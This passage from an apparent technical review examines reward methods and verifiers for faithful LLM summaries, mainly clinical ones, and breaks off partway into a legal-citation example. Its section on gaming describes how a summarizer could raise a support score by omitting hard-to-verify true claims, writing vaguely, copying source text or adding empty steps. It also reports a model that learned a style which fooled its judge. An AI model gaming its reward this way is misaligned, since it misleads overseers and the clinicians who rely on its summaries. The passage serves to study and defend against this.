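reward = format + correctness + 2 × (g + 1)/2.

The table applies this to four invented responses, counting each as either correct or incorrect. The last column gives their advantages if the four form a group.

| Response | g | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
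| Right and grounded | 0.8 | 1 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.8 | +1.49 |
| Right, with neutral support | 0 | 1 + 1 + 1.0 = 3.0 | +0.09 |
| Wrong but grounded | 0.8 | 1 + 0 + 1.8 = 2.8 | −0.26 |
| Right but contradicted | −0.8 | 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2 | −1.31 |

A wrong answer that fits the record gets a higher reward than a right answer that the record contradicts. This ranking suits a summarizer, which should report what the source says, but it is more questionable for a diagnosis. Each response's advantage also depends on the other responses in the group. Without the first response, the wrong but grounded response would have an advantage of +0.39, and training would make that response more likely.

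### EvidenceRL's results

The table shows results before and after training on 1,000 patients. F1 measures how well the top three diagnoses match the reference diagnoses, according to an LLM judge. A diagnosis counts as grounded if g is above 0.5.

| Model | F1 | Diagnoses both correct and grounded | Correct diagnoses that are grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.0 → 54.5 | 31.8% → 61.6% | 72.5% → 87.5% |
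| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2 → 53.9 | 27.4% → 55.3% | 56.6% → 76.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44.2 → 46.8 | 35.1% → 42.4% | 66.0% → 76.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.5 → 49.3 | 31.0% → 38.0% | 56.3% → 65.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 52.2 → 54.9 | 39.1% → 44.4% | 63.1% → 69.0% |

On the bar exam, the grounded share of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers rose from 32.8% to 67.6%, while its accuracy rose only from 57.3% to 60.7%. The paper describes 173 test questions, but the accuracies are all multiples of 1/117, which suggests that the results cover only 117. If so, the gain in accuracy is four questions, well within the margin of error.

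The F1 gains are good evidence that the two Llama models improved at diagnosis. The grounding figures are weaker evidence, because they use the same entailment score that the training rewarded. They would rise even if the models had only learned to word their reasoning in ways that score well. Tamo and colleagues argue that using one grounding model for every method makes any bias affect all methods equally. But only a model trained on the score could have learned to exploit its biases.

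Their better reply is to measure again with an entailment model that wasn't used in the medical training. The share of diagnoses that were both correct and grounded rose by 1 to 16 percentage points on this measure, compared with 5 to 30 on the original. They suggest that the gains are smaller because the second model has no biomedical training. But the gains would also be smaller if the training had exploited the first model's errors, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Some of the remaining gain also comes from better diagnoses, since the measure requires correctness as well as grounding.

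When the team trained three of the models without the grounding reward, on format and correctness alone, average grounding was 12 to 21 points lower than with the full reward, but F1 was 3 to 5 points higher. For Gemma-3-12B, adding the grounding reward more than halved the improvement in F1.

The method also needs material that a summarizer usually lacks. Its correctness reward uses billing codes or exam answers. In the legal task, its grounding reward depends on gold evidence, because it compares each sentence with a passage that the dataset marks as the relevant authority.

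### Rewarding sentences instead of whole responses

EvidenceRL gives every word in a response the same advantage, so it can reinforce an unsupported sentence in an otherwise good response. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how common such sentences are in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*. On questions about news articles, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters gave faithful answers 67.4% of the time, but only 6% of its reasoning traces were faithful in every sentence.

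The 6% figure makes the traces look less faithful than they are, because one unfaithful sentence fails a whole trace. In traces that led to correct answers, about 79% of sentences were faithful. At that rate, if errors were independent, a 12-sentence trace would have only a 6% chance of being fully faithful. When the researchers counted only the sentences that most affected the answer, 39% of traces were fully faithful, which is still well below the figure for answers.

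Their method, FaithRL, changes both how the model generates responses and how it earns rewards:

1. The model writes its reasoning, and a small verifier called HHEM-2.1 checks each sentence against the source.
2. At the first unfaithful sentence, the program cuts the trace. The model then writes a new continuation from the last faithful sentence.
3. If the final answer is wrong, the whole response gets −1. If it is right, each faithful sentence gets +1 and each unfaithful one gets −1.
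4. Faithful sentences that repeat earlier ones lose part of their reward.

Suppose a model reads note 2 correctly and then writes, "Note 3 shows no bleeding since Monday." FaithRL cuts the trace before that sentence, and the new continuation begins, "Note 3 shows no bleeding on Tuesday night." If the old version scores −1 and the new one +1, their shared opening averages 0, while the endings keep −1 and +1. The training signal therefore applies to the sentence where the reasoning went wrong and to what followed it.

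The fourth step became necessary because models learned to write correct but uninformative sentences. The program compares each faithful sentence with all earlier ones and treats a similarity above 0.9 as a repeat. The first repeat of a sentence earns 0.8, the second 0.6, and the fifth nothing. A separate penalty applies to repeated strings of words. Neither penalty catches an uninformative sentence that is new, so "The notes concern a patient in hospital" would earn the full reward the first time it appeared.

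The table shows average faithfulness and accuracy over five question sets, in that order. Accuracy here is word overlap with the correct answer.

| Model | Before training | Reward for answers only | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

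The faithfulness figures are more convincing than EvidenceRL's because a different model, Qwen3-32B, judged the results. These figures cover only the final answers, but on the news questions Qwen3-32B also judged the reasoning sentences. Among traces with correct answers, the share of unfaithful sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the DeepSeek model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B.

Rewarding only correct answers lowered answer faithfulness for both Qwen3 models but raised it for the DeepSeek model. In EvidenceRL, rewarding only format and correctness raised average grounding for all three models tested. An answer-only reward is therefore an unreliable way to improve grounding, but it doesn't always reduce it.

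Most of FaithRL's benefit seems to come from the new continuations. Without them, the DeepSeek model's faithfulness was 67.2%, barely higher than before training and 10 points lower than with the answer-only reward. Removing the penalty for similar sentences lowered faithfulness by only about 2 points, and removing the one for repeated strings lowered it by about 6. So sentence rewards alone may do little to make the final answer more faithful, even when the verifier is reasonably accurate. On 200 responses that people labelled, HHEM-2.1 had a precision of 86% and a recall of 83%.

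FaithRL also needs reference answers, because it rewards a faithful sentence only if the final answer is correct. Without that condition, a model could earn the full reward for true statements about the source that don't address the question.

### Rubrics written by clinicians

A step reward can also come from a list of criteria. For *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians to write yes-or-no criteria for five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient, and reviewing the decision. An LLM judge checks each step only against the criteria for its stage. The program then compares the step with others the model took in similar situations.

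The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of medical questions. "Criteria per response" means that all the steps in a response shared one combined score.

| Model | Before training | Answers only | Answers and criteria per response | Answers and criteria per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6 | 41.0 | 41.5 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.5 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 61.2 |

Training on scores for individual steps added 5 to 7 points, while training on combined scores added almost nothing. A combined score can reward a poor search because a later step used the evidence well. The models also met more of the criteria after training, but they had been rewarded for doing so. Even then, the larger model met only 41% of the criteria for applying evidence and 19% of those for reviewing the decision. Zhang and colleagues warn that models may learn to satisfy the criteria without removing every unsupported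 claim.

FaithMed's method of selecting criteria could also cause a problem in a summarizer. It started with 26 criteria and used an automatic procedure to merge, rewrite or remove them, leaving 15. The procedure removes any criterion that responses meet more than 95% of the time, because it rarely separates good responses from bad ones. But 99% of summaries might meet a criterion such as "invents no allergies", and it could still be the most important one. A medical expert reviewed FaithMed's final list, and a developer who copies the procedure should keep that step.

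### Checks that need no language model

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, avoided LLM judges by choosing a domain where a program can check each claim. They first taught models to analyse chess positions in a fixed format, with claims about each candidate move such as whether it captures a piece and how likely it is to win. During training, a program checked these claims against the rules and a chess engine's output. The method, called verifiable process supervision, gives more weight to the kinds of claim the model still gets wrong most often.

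Training one model only on its choice of move raised its accuracy from 21.5% to 54.1%, but the share of positions in which it chose the move its own analysis rated highest fell from 97.8% to 31.2%. When training also checked the model's claims, accuracy was 54.5% and that share was 98.5%. On school mathematics problems, a smaller model trained only on answers reached 76.0% accuracy, with 65.8% of its arithmetic steps correct. Checking the steps during training left accuracy almost unchanged, at 76.3%, and raised the share of correct steps to 90.5%.

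The team also trained a chess model with rewards from an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which rated relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. Two other LLM judges then rated the results from 1 to 5.

| Training reward | Rating by GPT-4o | Rating by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of move only | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Choice of move and GPT-4o-mini's ratings | 2.25 | 2.65 |
| Choice of move and checks on claims | 3.42 | 3.50 |

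The model trained on a judge's ratings got lower ratings from other judges than the model trained without those ratings. Kim and colleagues report that it often wrote as if thinking aloud, and they suggest that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, mistook this style for careful reasoning. The comparison shows how a model can learn to get high ratings from one particular judge. It doesn't show that LLM judges always make poor rewards, because GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model and it rated general qualities instead of checking each claim.

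A program can check whether a dose, date or quotation in a clinical summary appears in the notes. A reward based only on such checks would provide no training signal for claims that need interpretation, such as "new" or "no bleeding".

*Verifiable Rewards Beyond Math and Code* (2026) proposes CorVer, a method that bases its reward on how often terms occur together in a large body of text. These counts take little compute, but they measure whether a claim is generally plausible, not whether the source supports it. For example, "apixaban" and "5 mg" appear together in many medical texts, so a high count would not show whether a particular patient's doctor ordered 5 mg or 2.5 mg.

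### Rewarding each link between search, evidence and reasoning

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, studied models that alternate between thinking and searching, and defined three links that can each fail:

- **Thought to search:** the search follows from a gap that the model has just identified.
- **Evidence to thought:** the next piece of reasoning makes proper use of what the search returned.
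- **Thought to answer:** the last piece of reasoning supports the final answer.

An LLM judge rated the second link, and entailment models, word matching or an LLM judge rated the others. For Search-R1, a model rewarded only for correct answers, the judge accepted 56% of the links from evidence to thought on questions that require several facts. A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how often these links are accepted. Two versions of Search-R1 answered 48.0% and 48.8% of one set of questions correctly, but the judge accepted 68.5% of the links in the first version and 24.1% in the second.

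The team then added link-based rewards to the training. They report that, compared with a similar Search-R1 model, the link from evidence to thought improved by about 14% and the link from thought to answer by about 7.7%, with somewhat better accuracy.

Separate scores show where a model needs to improve, but a good score on one link doesn't establish that an answer is grounded. If a model wrote an unsupported claim in its reasoning, such as "the patient had no bleeding all week", and repeated it in its answer, the link from thought to answer would be perfect. Only the link from evidence to thought would show the error. Different measures of the same link can also disagree. On the questions that require several facts, 77% of Search-R1's answers followed from its last thought according to word matching, but only 46% did according to an entailment model.

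### How a summarizer could game the reward

The strongest reason for caution is that a summarizer can earn a higher support score by writing a worse summary. In the second section's invented example, the five claims about the patient on apixaban scored 0.94, 0.97, 0.62, 0.31 and 0.88, with an average of 0.74. A model rewarded for the average could raise it in several ways:

- **Omission:** Leaving out the reason for the drug and the word "new" raises the average to 0.93.
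- **Vagueness:** "She received treatment for a heart problem" is easy to support but doesn't tell the next doctor which drug she takes.
- **Copying:** "No bleeding or bruising seen this shift" is certain to match note 3, but a reader of the summary can't tell which shift it means.
- **Empty steps:** In its reasoning, the model can state obvious facts about the notes and collect a reward for each.

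Training a model on the average score of its claims can teach it to leave out true claims that are hard to verify, as well as false ones. Adding a claim raises the average only if the claim scores above the current average. A summary with only the drug and the dose averages 0.955, and every other claim would lower that average, even if the claim is true. The model would first drop the reason for the drug, which is probably true and useful to the next doctor but has the lowest score because it is hard to verify.

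A sum creates different incentives. Suppose each accepted claim earns 1 point and each rejected claim costs c points. If the verifier accepts a claim with probability p, adding the claim pays on average when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c).

With c = 1, including a claim raises the expected score if the verifier is more than 50% likely to accept it. With c = 4, the likelihood must be above 80%. A higher penalty discourages guessing but makes the model leave out more true claims. Easy claims raise the expected score at any penalty, so training also encourages the model to fill the summary with trivial facts.

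### How well the defences work

Rewarding correct answers prevents some gaming, because a vague or empty response rarely contains the right answer. In EvidenceRL and FaithRL, accuracy rose along with grounding. With FaithRL, Qwen3-1.7B also generated about an eighth as many words as it did with answer-only training, and its accuracy still improved. That makes question answering more efficient, but a similar drop in the length of summaries could mean that important facts are missing, which a support score wouldn't reveal.

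Requiring certain claims is a more direct defence against omission. In the chess experiments, a missing claim earned zero, the same as a wrong one. One model went from analysing 2.2 different moves per position to 3.1, and the share of the engine's best moves that it considered rose from 21% to 44%. When the model was trained only on its choice of move, it analysed 1.6 different moves per position, partly because it repeated itself.

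A hospital could similarly require a discharge summary to list each new drug with its dose and reason, any allergies, and any complications. The rules would have to accept "not recorded" when the notes don't mention an item. Otherwise, a requirement to report on bleeding would push the model towards writing "no bleeding" for days that no note covers. A fixed list also can't cover every fact that matters for a particular patient.

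Preference optimization can use a verifier without reference answers. A developer collects pairs of responses to the same input, uses the verifier to decide which is better, and trains the model to make the better one more likely relative to the other. Tamo and colleagues tried this as a comparison, using eight models' answers to questions about each patient. They paired the best-grounded and worst-grounded responses if their scores differed enough, regardless of whether the diagnoses were correct. This gave 2,292 pairs.

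For two of the Gemma models, training on these pairs improved the grounding measures more than EvidenceRL's own method did. On Gemma-3-4B, the share of correct diagnoses that were grounded reached 86.4%, compared with 76.4% under EvidenceRL's method, with almost the same F1. The Llama models gained much less F1 from the pairs than from EvidenceRL's method. The same entailment model chose the pairs and measured the results, so the grounding figures have the weakness described earlier. Some models may also have improved by imitating better ones, since the preferred responses came from all eight models.

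F1 didn't fall for any of the six models trained on these pairs. This is only weak evidence that they didn't learn to omit things, because the instructions required five diagnoses in every response. A summarizer has no such requirement, so it has more room to leave things out. A developer could keep a pair only if the preferred summary covers at least as many of the required items as the rejected one, so that a shorter summary can't win just by making fewer claims.

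### Why the checker should differ from the training verifier

Training can make a summarizer better and its verifier worse. Suppose that 10 of every 100 claims are unsupported and the verifier catches 7 of those 10. In the extreme case, training removes those 7 and leaves the other 3. The share of unsupported claims falls from 10% to 3 in 93, or about 3%. But the verifier's catch rate on the new summaries falls from 70% to zero, so the summaries appear to contain no errors.

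Real training is less complete, and a verifier won't always miss the same kind of claim. But training still removes errors that the verifier detects, so error rates measured before training are likely to understate the rates afterwards. A second verifier helps if it makes different mistakes, but two entailment models or two LLM judges may make many of the same ones. To find out how many errors remain, the developer needs people to label a random sample of the trained model's summaries, including claims that the training verifier accepts.

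## How clinical summaries are checked against the patient record

A summary is hard to check against a patient's record because many people write the record, at different times and for different purposes, and nobody edits their notes into one consistent account. The claims about the patient on apixaban show five problems this causes.

The first is the length of the record. In VeriFact, Chung and colleagues' study of hospital summaries, the patients' records had a median of 25 notes of about 375 words each. A current language model could read that much in one pass. But those records come mostly from intensive care, and complete records can be far longer. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) has a separate category for questions whose earliest relevant fact is more than 180,000 tokens away, or about 360 notes of 375 words. A letter showing that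 the patient's atrial fibrillation wasn't "new" could be that far back.

Copied text is another problem. Suppose a doctor lowers the dose to 2.5 mg on Thursday, but six later notes still contain Monday's plan of "5 mg twice daily", pasted in from earlier notes. Most of the record then supports the old dose. Copies also crowd other evidence out of search results. VeriFact removes exact duplicates, but a copy with one changed word still takes a place that another fact could have had.

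Notes can also conflict. If the ward doctor writes that a patient's apixaban is for atrial fibrillation and a pharmacist writes that it is for a clot in the leg, a verifier that finds only one of the notes will give a confident verdict on why the patient takes the drug.

A patient's treatment can also change after a note is written. On Monday evening, Note 2 supports the claim "takes apixaban". If a surgeon stops the drug on Wednesday, the note still matches the claim, but the claim is false by the time the patient goes home.

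Finally, some events are never recorded in the notes. The patient may have told a nurse on Tuesday that her gums were bleeding, and the nurse may have been too busy to write it down. No search of the notes could then find evidence against "no bleeding".

### How VeriFact works

VeriFact checks a "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that tells what happened during the stay. It has four steps:

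1. Split the text into sentences, or have a language model rewrite it as simple claims.
2. Split every note in the record in the same way, and store each resulting fact with the type of note, the type of author and the time.
3. For each claim, search the stored facts and keep the 5 to 50 most relevant. The best version searches by both meaning and shared words, and a second model then ranks the results again.
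4. Give the claim and these facts to an LLM judge, which returns a verdict and a reason.

The judge therefore reads only the extracted facts, not the notes. This makes long records manageable, but step 2 can distort the evidence, just as splitting a summary can distort a claim. For example, if step 2 rewrites "No bleeding or bruising seen this shift" as "The patient had no bleeding", only the time stored with the fact suggests that it covers a single night.

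Each claim gets one of three verdicts. "Supported" means that the record supports the whole claim. "Not supported" means that the record contradicts the claim or supports only part of it. "Not addressed" means that the record doesn't mention the claim. A clinician might keep a "not addressed" claim if it is new information from the bedside.

In the paper's example, the summary of a man with an infected bile duct contained 30 claims, and VeriFact accepted 27. It correctly rejected the claim that doctors had put him on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, since the tube was for a procedure, according to the nursing notes. It labelled a history of heart muscle disease "not supported" and vomiting "not addressed", even though its reason for both was that they didn't appear in the retrieved facts. Chung and colleagues found that VeriFact generally overused "not supported" and underused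 "not addressed" compared with clinicians.

### The order of the evidence

Another case shows that the order of conflicting evidence can change a verdict. The claim was that a patient became confused because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of his methadone. A nurse had recorded the mix-up, but two doctors attributed the confusion to infection. The judge's verdict was "not supported" when VeriFact listed the seven retrieved facts by relevance, but "supported" when it listed them by date. The explanation for the second verdict cited only the nurse's note, although no one had written in the notes that the mix-up caused the confusion.

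Chung and colleagues conclude from their overall results that the judge was insensitive to the order and dates of the facts, which is roughly true for sentences but doubtful for single claims. With 50 facts found by meaning alone, agreement with clinicians on single claims was 83.2% when the facts were sorted by relevance and 87.6% when they were sorted by time, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Dates seem to help on average, although the dated list led to the worse verdict in the Ambien case.

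### The clinicians' labels

Each patient in the dataset has two summaries of their hospital stay, one from the original doctor and one that a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote from the notes. The same model also split the text into claims and judged them, so it may have missed some of its own errors.

Three clinicians checked each statement, and their majority verdict became its reference label. All three gave different verdicts on 478 statements. Two more clinicians then labelled those statements, and another helped settle any still in dispute.

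The doctors who wrote the original courses had information that the dataset doesn't contain, such as notes from other wards and conversations with the patient. Many of their statements therefore have no support in the available notes, even if they are true.

*NEJM AI* published the study in December 2025, after a preprint in January. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) is the matching dataset. It has 13,070 statements, compared with 13,290 in the preprint, and adds verdicts from newer judges, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. It also includes the facts each judge saw, so researchers can separate failures of search from failures of judgement. The results below are from the preprint.

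### Why 92.7% and 88.5% aren't comparable

The preprint's abstract compares VeriFact's best agreement with the reference labels, 92.7% for sentences, with the highest agreement between clinicians, 88.5% for single claims, and suggests that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician at this task. The table instead compares agreement on the same unit of text. Its last column merges the two negative verdicts.

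| Text checked | Clinicians with each other | VeriFact with reference labels | VeriFact, two verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| Model-written, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| Human-written, single claims | 73.3% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Human-written, sentences | 66.6% | 66.8% | 78.5% |

The columns still measure different things. The clinicians' figure is the average agreement between two individuals, each of whom makes mistakes, while VeriFact's is its agreement with a majority vote, which removes many of those mistakes. A fairer test would measure how often an additional clinician matches the majority.

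That depends on why clinicians disagree. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two verdicts. If all claims are equally hard and clinicians err independently, 88.5% agreement between pairs means each clinician is right about 93.9% of the time, and a fourth clinician would match the majority of the other three on 92.9% of claims. At the other extreme, if all the disagreement comes from claims so ambiguous that each clinician is in effect guessing, a fourth clinician would match the majority on only 88.5%.

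VeriFact's 88.8% on single claims is at the bottom of that range. The same calculation for sentences gives a range of 84.7% to 90.0%, and VeriFact's 92.7% is above it. On single claims from human-written text, VeriFact did worse than the clinicians even without this adjustment. VeriFact has therefore been shown to outperform the clinicians only on sentences in model-written text. Chung and colleagues also chose the best of 72 configurations using the same data on which they report results, but this probably raised the scores only slightly, since several other configurations scored almost as well.

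### What VeriFact catches

These agreement figures don't show how many unsupported claims VeriFact caught, but combining two of the published figures gives an upper limit.

For single claims in model-written text, with two possible verdicts, VeriFact's best configuration agrees with the clinicians 89.3% of the time, and Gwet's coefficient is 0.88. This coefficient has the same form as kappa, but its chance agreement for two verdicts is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the share of claims the clinicians flag and the share VeriFact flags. Allowing for rounding, these figures imply that π is at most 8.0%, so the two shares add up to at most 16.1%. The clinicians and VeriFact disagree on 10.7% of claims, so both flag at most (16.1 − 10.7) / 2, or 2.7%, of all claims.

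Negative-specific agreement, the measure Goo and colleagues used to compare verifiers on citations, is then at most about 0.34. A verifier that marks every claim as supported would also have matched the reference labels more often than VeriFact did, unless VeriFact missed about three quarters of the unsupported claims.

Better search may have made VeriFact catch fewer unsupported claims. Its weakest configuration retrieved only five facts, all from the current stay, and agreed with the reference labels on 62.0% of claims. By the same calculation, it correctly flagged between 3.5% and 4.8% of all claims, compared with at most 2.7% for the best configuration. With five facts, the judge rejected many supported claims because the search had missed their evidence, but it also rejected more of the unsupported ones. With 50 facts from the whole record, the judge had more evidence for true claims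 but also more text that could resemble support for false ones. For example, a note from an earlier stay that reports no bleeding might lead it to accept "no bleeding" for this one.

A hospital that picks the configuration with the highest agreement could therefore pick one that catches fewer errors. *Search Broadly, Seek Evidence on Both Sides, Decide Narrowly* (2026) describes a system for verifying events across a patient's record. It always reports the rate of false support alongside the share of supported claims the system recognises. Reporting both also prevents a system from looking safe just because it often declines to decide.

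VeriFact was much better at flagging unsupported claims in the human-written hospital courses, where its negative-specific agreement with the reference labels was between 0.71 and 0.73. This is partly because the measure tends to be higher when unsupported claims are common, but the errors probably differ too. A doctor may include something from a bedside conversation that isn't in the notes, while a model's errors tend to be slight distortions of something in them.

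Chung and colleagues warn that VeriFact may do worse if a clinician edits a model's draft and adds information from outside the notes. With only two possible verdicts, agreement on individual claims would fall from 89.3% towards 79.2%. A hospital would need to mark the clinician's additions, or VeriFact would flag many of them because they aren't in the notes.

### How clinicians grade errors

A verifier counts a wrong dose and a wrong time for a heart rate reading as one error each, but only the wrong dose is likely to harm the patient. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, graded errors by their possible consequences. In each of 18 experiments, GPT-4 wrote notes from transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations, producing 450 notes in total. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the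 transcript, and every sentence of the transcript for relevant facts missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |
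| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

A hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, as Asgari and colleagues emphasise, but omissions were so much more common that there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The percentages also understate how often a reader would meet an error. The notes had about 29 sentences each, so a hallucination rate of 1.47% of sentences means one hallucination every two or three notes on average.

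Of the hallucinations, 43% were fabrications, 30% contradicted something established in the consultation, 17% mixed up unrelated topics, and 10% gave a cause that nobody had stated. An unsupported reason for the drug in the apixaban summary would belong to the last group. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of a note that contains instructions for other staff.

The framework rates the risk of major errors by combining harm and likelihood, as safety assessments for medical devices do. Harm has five levels, from "minor" (a small injury or inconvenience to one patient) to "catastrophic" (deaths or permanent disability among several patients). The death of one patient counts as "major". Likelihood also has five levels, based on how often the error occurs. An invented 5 mg dose for a patient on 2.5 mg could be rated a higher risk than a much more frequent error about when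 her heart rate settled.

The likelihood part is hard to apply with so few notes. "Very low" means less than 1%, but a single error in 25 notes is already 4%. The best experiment for omissions had no major ones in 25 notes, but the true rate could still be up to about 11% of notes.

The team arrived at that experiment by repeatedly revising the instructions, which eventually reduced major omissions from 61 to none. The improvement may be smaller on new consultations, because the team developed and tested its instructions on the same small set. Major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47 when the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it, instead of writing the note directly.

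Asgari and colleagues, who all worked for a company that makes software for writing clinical notes, say that careful engineering can bring AI error rates below those of humans. They use an earlier study for comparison, which found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. In their own experiment, notes written by clinicians had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than AI-written notes, so the AI's advantage isn't clear for omissions, the most common kind of error.

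Hallucination rates from different studies vary too widely to compare directly. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only two of the 30 tested their systems on data from another institution or population, and only one analysed the risk to patients.

*CARE* (2026) describes a safety layer for medical summaries that labels each sentence separately for support and importance. A sentence is "partial" if the record supports its main claim but a clinically relevant detail is imprecise, and "unsupported" if it distorts the clinical meaning, for instance by reversing a negation or saying that a test value rose when it fell. Each sentence is also labelled essential, relevant or not relevant. Treatment changes are essential, so a reviewer with little time could check a flagged sentence about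 the apixaban dose first.

Under CARE's definition, a sentence is also unsupported if it leaves out a turning point that changes the clinical meaning. "Started apixaban on Monday" would be unsupported if a surgeon had stopped the drug on Wednesday, even though note 2 supports every word. This definition catches some misleading omissions, but only those that affect a sentence already in the summary.

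A list of required items, like the one suggested in the previous section, can prevent some other omissions. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a system that uses such a list for heart failure. The system answers a fixed set of questions about the disease from the patient's record, writes the summary from the answers, and links key details to their source documents. In a pilot study, physicians who relied on these summaries often reviewed records faster without losing accuracy.

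### Why a quality score doesn't establish support

Many evaluations rate the summary as a whole. The Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9), which Emma Croxford and colleagues published in 2025, covers nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and brevity. Researchers have also had LLM judges fill it in, which is much cheaper than paying clinicians.

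Such a score is useful for comparing two summarizers, and it measures qualities that a support check doesn't, such as whether a busy doctor can find the main point. But a summary with a dangerously wrong dose can still get a high total if it is clear, concise and complete, because it would deserve good marks on most of the nine qualities. The accuracy rating doesn't identify which claim is wrong, and an LLM judge can rate accuracy without comparing each claim with the record. Evidence that the judge usually agrees with clinicians' marks doesn't show that it would notice the wrong dose.

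*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* shows how an average can make a difference look small. A handoff note tells the next team about a patient who is moving from the emergency department to a ward. On a scale of 1 to 5, the model's notes averaged 4.52 for correctness and the physicians' notes 4.90, but 35% of the ratings for the model's notes were below 5, compared with 9% for the physicians' notes. On patient safety, the model's notes averaged 4.06 and the physicians' notes 4.50. The model in that study is now old, but averages can hide differences in the ratings of any model.

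### Notes made from recorded visits

An AI scribe records a conversation between a doctor and a patient, transcribes it and drafts a note. The source is the audio, and errors can enter during transcription or drafting. If the doctor says "2.5 milligrams" and the transcript has "5 milligrams", a verifier that reads only the transcript will pass a note with the wrong dose. Asgari and colleagues also started from transcripts, so their error rates exclude transcription errors.

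In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario examined how the province had approved AI scribes. The tests used two simulated conversations and covered 20 scribes that the province had approved for purchase. According to *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, nine invented information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details. Every scribe had a problem in at least one conversation. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) adds that the invented information included referrals for therapy and blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and that 12 scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.

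The finding that nine of 20 scribes invented something is roughly consistent with Asgari and colleagues' figure of 1.47%. The two figures differ mainly because the first counts products and the second counts sentences. If every scribe had the same chance of inventing something in each note, a chance of about 26% would lead to nine of 20 doing so at least once in two notes. Asgari and colleagues found 0.42 hallucinated sentences per note. If these occurred at random, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one.

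Two conversations are also too few to rank the products. A scribe that put invented content in 26% of its notes would still have a 55% chance of producing two notes without any, so the 11 scribes with no invented content may be no better than the other nine.

Ontario's procurement minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that medical practitioners would always review the notes before making a decision (105.9 The Region, *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, 2026). The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, similarly considers the inaccuracies a manageable risk if buyers are disciplined and people review the output.

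A doctor's review is a better safeguard for a visit note than for a discharge summary, because the doctor was in the room and may remember prescribing 2.5 mg. Review is weaker at catching omissions, because there is no wrong text to notice, and when a doctor signs twenty notes at the end of the day. Chung and colleagues argue that vigilance alone can't ensure accuracy in long clinical texts generally. A hospital could test how well its doctors review notes by planting errors, as long as it removes them before the notes enter the record.

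An error that the doctor misses becomes part of the record. If a scribe's note wrongly gives the dose as 5 mg and the clinic deletes the recording, the note may be the only evidence of what the doctor prescribed. A verifier such as VeriFact will then confirm the wrong dose in any discharge summary that repeats it.

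## How legal summaries and the authorities they cite are checked

In some ways, a court judgment is a simpler source than a patient's record. It is one edited text, often with numbered paragraphs, and its authors meant it to be consistent. But it also sets out arguments that the court rejects, and it relies on earlier cases that a reader may want to use too. A reviewer of a legal summary therefore has five things to check, roughly in order of difficulty:

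- The authority exists. An authority is a case, statute or other legal source.
- The quotation is exact.
- The cited passage supports the proposition, which is the point that the summary cites it for.
- The passage is the court's holding, meaning its ruling on a question it had to decide. It isn't a party's argument, or a dissent by a judge who disagreed with the majority.
- The authority is still good law, meaning that no later decision has overturned it.

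### One summary with five errors

The judgment, parties and cases in this example are invented. A flood destroyed goods that Ms Harlow had left with Denby Storage, and her contract limited Denby's liability to $500. In 2024, an appeal court ruled that the limit didn't apply.

- Paragraph 12: "Denby submits that a signature shows that the customer has read the terms."
- Paragraph 19: "In Marsh v. Orrin Freight, we held that an unusually harsh term binds a customer only if the company took reasonable steps to point it out."
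- Paragraph 23: "Denby took no such steps, so the limit does not bind Ms Harlow."
- Paragraph 31 (Judge Pell, dissenting): "The limit stood in plain type above her signature. I would enforce it."

In 2026, a higher court overruled Marsh. Soon afterwards, a language model that had only the Harlow judgment wrote a summary of five sentences, each with a different error.

| Sentence in the summary | What is wrong | What can settle it |
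|---|---|---|
| The court applied Marsh v. Orrin Freight and Teale v. Corby Haulage. | No case called Teale exists, and the judgment doesn't mention one. | Lookup |
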